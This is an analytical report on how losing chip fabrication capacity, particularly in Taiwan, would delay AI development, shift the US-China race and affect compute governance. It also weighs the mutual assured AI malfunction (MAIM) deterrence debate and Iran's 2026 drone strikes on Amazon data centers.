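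Suppose a country's leading AI company has 20 percent of the country's AI chips and uses 63 percent of them for research, or about 13 percent of national compute. Pooling the country's chips in one project would raise that share to 90 percent, about seven times as much. The country could therefore lose 86 percent of its chips, pool the rest, and still give its leading project as much research compute as before.

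But pooling is a one-time gain. A sevenfold increase in hardware equals about two years of growth at the current rate, and after that the project depends on new chips again. Pooling therefore hides the effects of a short stoppage much better than those of a long one.

The 90 percent figure is also very optimistic. The country's chips belong to many companies, come in several incompatible designs and sit in scattered data centers with slow connections between them. Researchers could use scattered chips to run many separate experiments or AI assistants, but would struggle to train one large model on them. Hospitals, banks and software companies would lose the chips that now serve them, and the AI companies would lose the revenue that pays for their next chips. A government might accept all this in a war, but would find it harder to accept after an ambiguous failure at a foreign factory.

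Pooling offsets lost chip production only if the loss is what persuades the government to act. A government willing to seize chips after a loss might also seize them beforehand if it believed superintelligence was close. The pooling would then have happened anyway, and would not offset any of the loss. In the model, the loss is likely to be what persuades the government, so a blockade of Taiwan could backfire by prompting it to pool chips.

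### How far to trust the estimate

The model assumes that the country keeps racing and keeps paying for its planned data centers after the loss. But investors might stop funding them, and insurers and lenders would worry about another attack. According to the model's notes, an attack would probably scare off private funding unless the government replaced it. If construction stopped, the delay would be longer than the model estimates.

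In a plain production stoppage, the financial case for continuing to build data centers looks fairly strong. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Few owners would abandon a nearly finished building over that loss. But the estimate covers a delay of known length at one site. In a real stoppage, owners wouldn't know when chips would return, and some borrow heavily.

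Data center construction also affects how quickly a country can replace lost chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time from approval to running chips at 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. If a country lost data centers along with the chips inside them, new chips might have to wait for new buildings, and the eight-month recovery in the formula would be too fast. If it lost only fab output, construction would instead speed recovery, because builders could finish data centers during the stoppage and owners could fill them quickly once chips arrived.

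Software progress is the weakest input, because nobody has observed AI research under a severe loss of chips. The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates from a period when computing power and software improved together, so it is hard to tell how software would progress if computing power stopped growing. If software research needs little computing power, a delay of one to five years is too long an estimate. If it needs a lot, or if superintelligence takes far more computing power than the target assumes, the delay could exceed five years.

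The baseline forecast also matters because a country replaces lost chips more slowly when production grows more slowly. Growth has slowed since 2023. A country that loses 90 percent of its installed chips returns to its starting level in six and a half months with a seven-month doubling time, and in more than eight months with a nine-month one. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between generations of chips.

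The model also leaves out damage to people, electricity and the wider economy, so it is best treated as a rough estimate of the effect of losing chips alone. Its claim that the delay would last years rather than decades is more reliable than any particular number in it. Whether a delay of this size would deter anyone is a separate question.

### Who would lose more

If all chip production in Taiwan stopped, the United States would lose far more than China, because most of the missing chips would have gone to American data centers. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. The European Union has less than 5 percent.

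The effect on the race depends on what share of its chip supply each side would lose, which for China depends on how much of its supply comes from Taiwan. China's supply includes chips that Chinese companies make, chips they buy legally from abroad and chips that smugglers bring in. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad.

On paper, Huawei is now China's main source of AI computing power. It overtook Nvidia after Washington tightened controls and official Nvidia exports paused, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Broadcom shipped Google processors equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone.

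Huawei's output also depends partly on foreign components. Its best chip of 2025 used processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will still depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that the stockpile will run out by the end of the year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

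Smuggled chips matter almost as much. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These are mainly Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes, so a stoppage in Taiwan would cut this supply as well. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, a practice Epoch AI described as generally legal at the time. In a war, the owners of those data centers might cut off their Chinese customers overnight.

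Legal imports could raise China's dependence on TSMC again. TSMC also makes Nvidia's H200, a chip that Washington and Beijing have each approved for sale in China. It is more powerful than any chip Nvidia could previously sell there, according to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*, which also reports the approvals.

If 660,000 is a third of China's total, the country had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Huawei's 880,000 would add 44 percent to that in a year, whereas growth at the world's rate would add 152 percent. On this rough comparison, if China kept only Huawei's output, it would lose about 70 percent of the new chips it needs to keep pace with the world. The United States would lose about 90 percent.

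Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. That fits the growth rates used above, at which a tenfold advantage is a lead of about 14 months. The table uses those rates to show where the United States and China would stand after a year without Taiwan's chips. The United States starts at 72 and China at 10, their percentage shares of world compute.

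| Case | United States | China | American advantage | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stoppage | 181 | 25 | 7.2 times | 12 months |
| China also loses 90% of its new chips | 83 | 12 | 7.2 times | 12 months |
| China loses about 70% (Huawei keeps producing) | 83 | 14 | 5.8 times | 10 months |
| China loses nothing | 83 | 25 | 3.3 times | 7 months |

The United States stays well ahead in every case. A one-year stoppage would shorten its lead by two months under the most realistic assumptions, or by five months if China somehow lost nothing. Even then, China would need about three years to catch up, and it would have to expand at the world's rate throughout, which its memory shortage makes very unlikely.

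The comparison is less reliable for a long stoppage because it assumes that a tenth of American supply survives. If Huawei made 1 percent as much as Nvidia had planned to, and Nvidia kept 10 percent of its planned output, Nvidia would still make ten times as much as Huawei. If Nvidia kept only 1 percent, the two companies would make the same amount. The surviving share depends on how much packaging capacity exists outside Taiwan and whether it can get wafers and memory. Both depend on a few plants that are still under construction.

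### Where the analysts disagree

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a shooting war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry and that everyone would lose access to it. It also argues that China would gain little from taking the island, because TSMC's engineers would be hard to win over, but that Chinese fabs would suffer less, because an enemy could hardly shut them down without bombing them. These claims are mostly consistent with the table. However, Chinese fabs depend on foreign parts and service more than the argument assumes, though shortages would take time to affect production.

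The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also sees the United States as badly exposed. Its article *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that fighting over Taiwan would put America's AI industry at risk. It recommends that Washington cite America's dependence on Taiwan when arguing for stability to American companies and to Beijing.

According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, export controls have reduced China's own stake in Taiwan's output. The fewer advanced chips China can buy from the island, the less it loses if they disappear. This is right about AI chips in principle, but China still has a good deal to lose because it gets some through smuggling and the H200 approvals.

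For the economy as a whole, by contrast, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That study traced chips of all kinds through the goods that contain them, and China's factories put huge numbers of ordinary chips into phones, cars and appliances. Bloomberg's war estimates, reported in Insurance Journal, also show China losing a larger share of its GDP. A Taiwan shock could therefore narrow America's lead in AI but hurt China more overall, and the Chinese government would have to weigh the two effects.

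American fabs also depend partly on China. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry 2026) reports that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China. China also has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. If Beijing cut these off during a conflict over Taiwan, some of the production that the table counts as surviving could stop too. The July model's author considers this leverage weaker and easier to work around than America's hold over advanced chips, and the helium shock supports the idea that chipmakers can outbid other buyers for small quantities of a scarce material. But the main seller of rare earths could refuse to sell at any price.

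How a disruption in Taiwan would affect the United States and China will change as each builds its own chipmaking capacity. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that if China stops depending on Taiwanese manufacturing much sooner than the United States does, any disruption there would leave the United States far more vulnerable. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China could make large numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if US enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment and components.

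American packaging plants should open sooner, and Amkor's is due to start production in early 2028. If the share of American supply that could survive a stoppage in Taiwan rose from 10 to 40 percent, a year-long stoppage would set the United States back about six months instead of ten. A stoppage would favor China most before those plants open, a period that overlaps with 2027 and 2028, which the AI Futures Project considers crucial years for AI development.

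## Arguments about sabotage as a deterrent

If sabotage could set an AI program back by a year or more, the threat of it might persuade a government not to race at all. The best-known case for this idea is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

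### The MAIM argument

The argument has five steps:

1. If one state alone built superintelligence and kept control of it, that state could dominate all the others and might even be able to disarm their nuclear forces.
2. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore face a threat to their survival whether the project succeeds or fails.
3. Rivals can detect such a project and disrupt it, because it needs scarce chips in enormous data centers.
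4. Rivals would rather run the risks of sabotage than accept domination or a loss of control.
5. The leading state knows all this, so it has little to gain from a bid for dominance.

The first step of the argument holds only if one state gets far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that this would happen, because China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that a short lead could grow very quickly once AI systems did AI research without people, a process they call an intelligence recursion.

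*Superintelligence Strategy* does not make clear whether it is predicting this standoff or recommending it. A defender of the paper, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's article, said it does both. States can already cripple each other's largest AI projects, and they should keep those projects vulnerable, for example by not hardening their data centers against attack.

The paper arranges sabotage as a ladder, from spying and covert tampering, through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, to attacks on things unrelated to AI. Its covert methods include insiders tampering with fabs, model weights and training data. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on the supply chain, writing that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Accidents at fabs don't support the upper end of that range, since even the 2011 earthquake stopped Renesas's factory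 for only about three months. A stoppage of years would probably require destroying many machines.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the argument is to hold if the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he estimates a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI and delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he estimates a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three steps hold.

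By the same estimates, there is a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, the outcome MAIM's critics fear most. The estimates don't include cases in which the threat alone persuades the United States to slow down. All three estimates are one researcher's judgments, and small changes to them matter a lot. At 80 percent each, their product would be 51 percent, and at 50 percent each, 12.5 percent.

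Delaney's six-month standard is hard to meet by attacking fabs. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, a stoppage that cut off 90 percent of new chips would have to last about seven months to put the industry six months behind. That is more than twice as long as Renesas took to recover fully from its fire.

### Denial and punishment

McKinney and Harris's plan to destroy TSMC's fabs relied on punishment, which threatens losses even if the act being deterred succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which makes the act less likely to succeed. Suppose a government values being first to superintelligence at *V*, thinks its chance of getting there first is *p*, and expects losses of *C* from trying. If it cares only about the average result, it goes ahead when *p* × *V* is larger than *C*. Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *C*.

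When the prize is enormous, sabotage has to prevent success almost completely to deter a state. If the prize *V* is worth 100 and the cost *C* of pursuing it is 10, sabotage that cuts the chance of success *p* from 60 percent to 20 percent still leaves an expected gain of 20, twice the cost. Sabotage would have to push *p* below 10 percent to make the attempt a losing bet. David Abecassis makes the same objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, doubting that mere delay would deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. He also grants that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might stop one even when the average result favored going ahead.

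Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which players act as governments in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept going at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small and that the results partly reflect what the games' designers thought sabotage could do. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and Stuxnet reached only about a tenth of Iran's centrifuges.

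Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, add that a state that halts its program ends up about as badly off as one that loses its program to sabotage, whereas continuing gives it at least some chance of winning. By this logic, the only things that deter a state from continuing are the money it could waste on the project and the danger of a wider conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop anyone. A rival that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may avoid the riskiest methods. They hope to delay a bid for dominance for some years, until states have a more stable arrangement they can verify. A delay of one to five years, the main estimate in the July 2026 model of lost computing power, would fit that aim. But their claim is weaker than the fifth step of the argument, in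 which the leading state decides not to race.

An attack on fabs would deny a rival's AI project new chips and punish the rival's economy by cutting off chips for cars, phones and other products. The closer the rival gets to superintelligence, the more a threat against fabs depends on punishment, because a late stoppage would delay the project only slightly but damage the rest of the economy as much as an earlier one.

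Strategists usually consider denial less likely to start a war than threats of punishment. Abecassis warns that if MAIM's denial is too weak, states will fall back on threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Fabs are hard to classify as AI or non-AI targets, because they supply AI companies and ordinary industry from the same production lines.

### Red lines and visibility

Deterrence needs a red line, an act that the other side knows will bring a response. Abecassis draws seven conditions for successful deterrence from the research on the subject:

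1. The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can tell when the rival crosses it.
3. The deterring state can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the state is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is larger than the rival's expected gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

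Abecassis thinks MAIM does worst on the first three. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do research on their own, as a clear case for sabotage. Abecassis answers that a recursion might happen too fast for rivals to notice and respond. It could also arrive gradually, with AI doing a little more of the research each month and no single step large enough to justify an attack. Developers often can't predict what their own next model will be able to do, and foreign intelligence services know less than the developers do.

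He also argues that the paper's proposal for states to demand inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A state has to know that its rival has crossed a red line before it can make the threat, but it needs the inspections to find out.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have said that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on its infrastructure. The generals have not defined how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This comparison only partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, because a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, while governments could disagree for months about whether AI systems were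 doing most of a company's research or all of it.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries that states monitoring their rivals will track chips and data centers, which are easy to count, and miss better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised American officials because its developers had used far less computing power than expected. Washington might also make the opposite mistake and prepare sabotage because China is stockpiling advanced chips, when Beijing is only building a national cloud service.

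Hendrycks and Khoja point out that poor visibility would make an AI race dangerous with or without MAIM. But a government with a plan to sabotage rivals has more ways to act on a false alarm than one without.

Abecassis would move the red lines to an earlier stage, such as fabricating chips or gathering many of them in one place. Outsiders can see a fab under construction years before it makes a wafer, and only ASML sells the EUV machines it needs. A red line at fabrication would meet the second and third conditions much better than one based on research. It would also forbid far more, since most advanced chips don't go into AI. Governments would then monitor and limit fabs, which they could also do by agreement, without any threat of sabotage.

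### Escalation and the pressure to strike early

A state that sabotages an AI project has to consider how its victim will respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war, and if Washington expected this, it would ignore the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, so that a small act of sabotage gives the other side a chance to negotiate before anything worse happens.

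The lower rungs of that ladder could disappear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Companies have strong reasons to improve their security, but MAIM requires them to leave weaknesses that criminals and spies also exploit.

Covert sabotage is less likely to cause escalation, but it may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, because the expectation of failure is enough to deter. This is true if the victim at least knows that sabotage caused the failure. Engineers might mistake tampering at a fab for an ordinary process fault, as staff at the Saudi petrochemical plant did in 2017. The victim would then lose chips without learning that it had provoked an attack.

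The incentive to strike first is where the nuclear comparison breaks down most clearly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worth launching:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from acting itself. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success makes sense for any prize above about 12. With a 10 percent chance, the prize must exceed 910. Submarines and hidden missiles kept *π* low during the Cold War, so neither side had a good reason to strike first.

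In the AI race, the equivalent of a first strike is reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything. The paper argues that whoever gets there first and controls it would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate, so nothing restrains the leader the way *D* does in the nuclear case. The threat of sabotage would restrain the leader somewhat by making success less likely. But sabotage also rewards whoever acts first. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government fears being attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, and so attacks first.

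Michael Mazarr, one of Rehman's coauthors at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program, which they described in September 2025 as ongoing preemption. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The war had more than one cause, but it gives reason to doubt that preemption stays limited.

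The pressure to strike early would be especially strong for an attack on fabs, which works best years in advance. A government relying on one couldn't wait for a recursion to begin, and would have to act against a rival that could truthfully say it had crossed no line. Escalating gradually would use up the time in which the attack was most effective.

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who consider preventive conflict over AI most likely, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND among those who consider it least likely. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, none of which would give one country total dominance. He reports that Chinese experts don't see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching, which removes the motive in Delaney's first claim as long as they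 hold that view.

Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while spreading out and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, favors making the whole AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Both plans use deterrence by denial against saboteurs. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts from industry, government and civil society scored possible security measures. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first for importance but was not among the ten most cost-effective measures.

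Making chip production more resilient conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which works better if AI development stays easy to disrupt. Every new packaging plant outside Taiwan makes disruption harder. Governments have reasons to want those plants that are unrelated to superintelligence, such as earthquake risk, so they are unlikely to forgo them for the sake of MAIM.

### What is different about fabs

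A data center running one company's AI research is a fairly narrow target, but a leading fab serves the whole world economy, and most leading-edge wafers go into products other than AI chips. A government that stopped a fab to slow one AI laboratory would also deprive phone makers, carmakers and hospitals of chips in dozens of countries, including its own. That makes the threat frightening but hard to believe. McKinney and Harris's plan to destroy TSMC's plants had the same problem.

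An attack on chip fabs meant to slow American AI would mostly harm Taiwan, or South Korea if it affected memory, and neither government decides how American companies do research. Deterrence works by giving the threatened party a way to avoid the harm, and Taiwan would have none. The attacker would also make enemies of the host country and everyone who buys its chips.

But the location of chip plants could also make attacking them more tempting. Wildeford and Delaney's nuclear argument concerns attacks on American territory, and covertly stopping production in a third country might seem less likely to provoke American retaliation. Mazarr's objection that neither side could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland is also weaker for chipmaking, which has so few suppliers.

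The United States and China depend partly on the same fabs, so a year without Taiwan's chips might shorten the American lead by only about two months. A government that feared its rival's dominance would gain very little from this, since the rival would still be ahead, but one that feared losing control of AI might welcome a delay for both sides.

Washington has less need for sabotage than Beijing because it can already slow Chinese chipmaking with export controls and withdrawal of service, which it can announce openly and reverse. Beijing has no comparable legal hold over TSMC or ASML. A Chinese threat against Taiwan's chipmaking will become more credible as China makes more of its own AI chips.

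### Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

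Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments. Services were still disrupted on March 11, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes show that a state at war will treat computing infrastructure as a target, and that placing it in a third country doesn't protect it. Amazon is an American company with data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, much as Nvidia is an American company whose chips are made in Taiwan.

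Iran's motive is less clear. Its Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because the American military used it, but Bahrain was the only site Iran did not hit directly, according to Amazon. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage there to debris from a downed drone. The American military did use Amazon's cloud, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

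The strikes are weak evidence for MAIM. They came one day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes them as part of a wider barrage against Gulf states. Iran was retaliating in an open war, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it made no demand about AI research that Washington could have met. The buildings mainly ran ordinary business services, so damaging them did not test whether an attack could delay a leading AI project.

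About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American technology companies as possible targets and threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates. It did not strike the data center. Fear of the American response could explain this, but so could the course of the war, or the threat may have been a bluff.

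## What fab disruption would do to compute governance

Most compute governance measures apply to new chips, so a fab stoppage would change how well they work. The effect would depend on how long the stoppage lasted and whose fabs it hit.

Three cases cover most possible fab disruptions. In a short outage, leading fabs stop for weeks and then recover, as they have after most accidents. In a long loss, most of the world's leading foundry capacity disappears for years, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. In one-sided damage, either only the fabs that supply the United States and its allies stop, or only China's do.

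| Lever | Short outage | Long loss | One-sided damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Little change | Few new chips to withhold; used and rented chips matter more | Stronger if China's fabs stop, weaker if Taiwan's do |
| Tool export controls | Little change | Allies compete for machines | Help decide whether the damaged side can rebuild |
| Tracking and on-chip mechanisms | Slight delay | Coverage nearly stops growing | Coverage grows only where fabs still run |
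| Production monitoring and caps | Inspectors must account for ruined wafers | Little to monitor until fabs reopen | The two sides want different caps |
| Reporting by data centers | No change | Becomes the main source of information | Most useful for the damaged side |

### Chip export controls in a shortage

An export control hurts a rival by withholding chips that others can buy, and after a long loss of fab output there would be few new chips to withhold. Suppose China would buy a tenth of Nvidia's output if the rules allowed it. A ban then denies China 10 of every 100 chips Nvidia makes. If output fell by 90 percent, Nvidia would make 10 chips for every 100 it makes now, and the same ban would deny China one.

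A fab disruption would automatically tighten the American rule on selling Nvidia's H200 to China, because the rule ties exports to US supply. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stopped refusing almost all sales of such chips to China and began to judge them case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China is no more than half of what goes to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. It must also certify that US supply is sufficient, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

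If American shipments fell from 100 units to 10, the limit on sales to China would fall from 50 to 5, and few exporters could honestly certify that American supply was sufficient. Legal sales would probably stop without any new decision by the US government, though the Chinese government might still see the cutoff as deliberate.

Smuggling would probably grow during a long loss of chip production. Higher chip prices alone would not guarantee this, because a smuggler earns the difference between a chip's price in China and its price elsewhere, and a shortage raises both. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, American buyers would lose a larger share of their new chips than Chinese buyers would, so the difference could shrink. But each smuggled chip would make up more of China's supply, and a government that wanted chips for strategic reasons could pay far above the market price. Smugglers could also turn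 to used chips in data centers abroad, which are harder to track than new ones leaving a factory.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that never cross China's border. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents Chinese customers computing power in Southeast Asian data centers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Enforcement this slow would do little during an outage lasting weeks.

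Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

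"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly $24 million of hardware at 2025 prices. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies when an operator that already has the chips starts renting them to Chinese companies.

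The threshold allows serious AI work. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that limit. At the same speed per chip, 760 H100s would take about 15 days.

Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, and so are the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

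The rule's leverage depends heavily on the supply of new chips. A data center that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." That threat is strong for an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation. It would weaken during a long loss of chip production, because the operator couldn't buy many chips anyway and Chinese customers would offer higher rents for those it had. In guidance published on May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told legitimate operators that they need not stop using chips already installed. Morrison Foerster also considers the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments open to challenge.

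Washington has other penalties that don't depend on chip supply. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, and the United States could add organizations to its Entity List. It is less certain that Washington would use these powers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. In a chip crisis, Washington would have even more reason to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, or with Malaysia and Singapore, where the chips are.

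Damage to only one side's fabs could raise or lower the value of these controls, depending on the side. If only China's fabs stopped, Chinese companies would lose Huawei's output and rely mainly on rented and smuggled chips, so the remote-access rule would matter more than it does now. If only Taiwan's stopped, the United States would have fewer chips to offer countries that cooperate, and Huawei could present itself as the reliable supplier. But Huawei's output is so small that it could win over few large customers for some years.

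### Tool controls and the race to rebuild

Replacing Taiwan's foundries would take years and many machines, including EUV machines, of which ASML makes only a few dozen a year. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe would all want those machines first, and so would Taiwan if it could rebuild. The governments that now cooperate to keep chipmaking tools from China would compete with one another for the same machines.

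The shortage would also remove the Dutch government's financial reason to resist American pressure, because ASML could sell the equipment that now goes to China to buyers elsewhere who urgently needed to rebuild. The Dutch would still object to American jurisdiction, and probably more strongly if Washington used the same powers to give American fabs priority.

A shortage of ordinary chips could divide the allies more than a shortage of advanced ones. If Taiwan stopped supplying them, European and Japanese carmakers would need more chips from Chinese fabs, which run on foreign tools. A ban on servicing those fabs, which some versions of the MATCH Act would impose, would then hurt the carmakers as well as China. The allies would probably keep refusing to sell China EUV machines, but they would be much less united on withholding parts and repairs for its older production lines.

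If sabotage damaged only China's fabs, existing export controls would prevent China from buying many of the replacement chipmaking tools, which could turn a temporary loss into a lasting one. Beijing might then hold the Netherlands and Japan, which enforce some of those controls, partly responsible for the damage, even if neither had anything to do with the attack.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has a similar problem. Every member of its executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between two treaty members. This is meant to stop a country from joining, building a chip industry and then leaving. But if an earthquake or attack destroyed fabs that supply the United States, China could veto the machines needed to replace them. Negotiators could avoid this by approving like-for-like replacements in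 advance, with inspectors watching the removal of the old machines.

### Tracking reaches only the chips that fabs still make

On-chip tracking would verify each chip's location. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that governments require tracking that owners cannot switch off in the next generation of AI chips, so that a chip without a verified location stops working. Peter Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Tang reports that some senators also want the Commerce Department to track AI chips.

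*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave on-chip location tracking its lowest grade for readiness, meaning that it lacked even working prototypes. It gave its highest grade to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones could be ready in months.

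A fab stoppage would leave most chips outside such a system. Suppose a government requires tracking on all new chips from today, and the world's stock of AI computing power normally doubles every nine months. The share of that stock with tracking then depends on when a stoppage begins:

| Case | Tracked after one year | Tracked after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No stoppage | 60% | 84% |
| 90% of new chips lost from the start | 13% | 35% |
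| 90% of new chips lost from the second year | 60% | 66% |

These figures assume that owners retire no old chips. In a shortage, most owners would keep old chips running, so untracked chips would also stay in use longer than usual.

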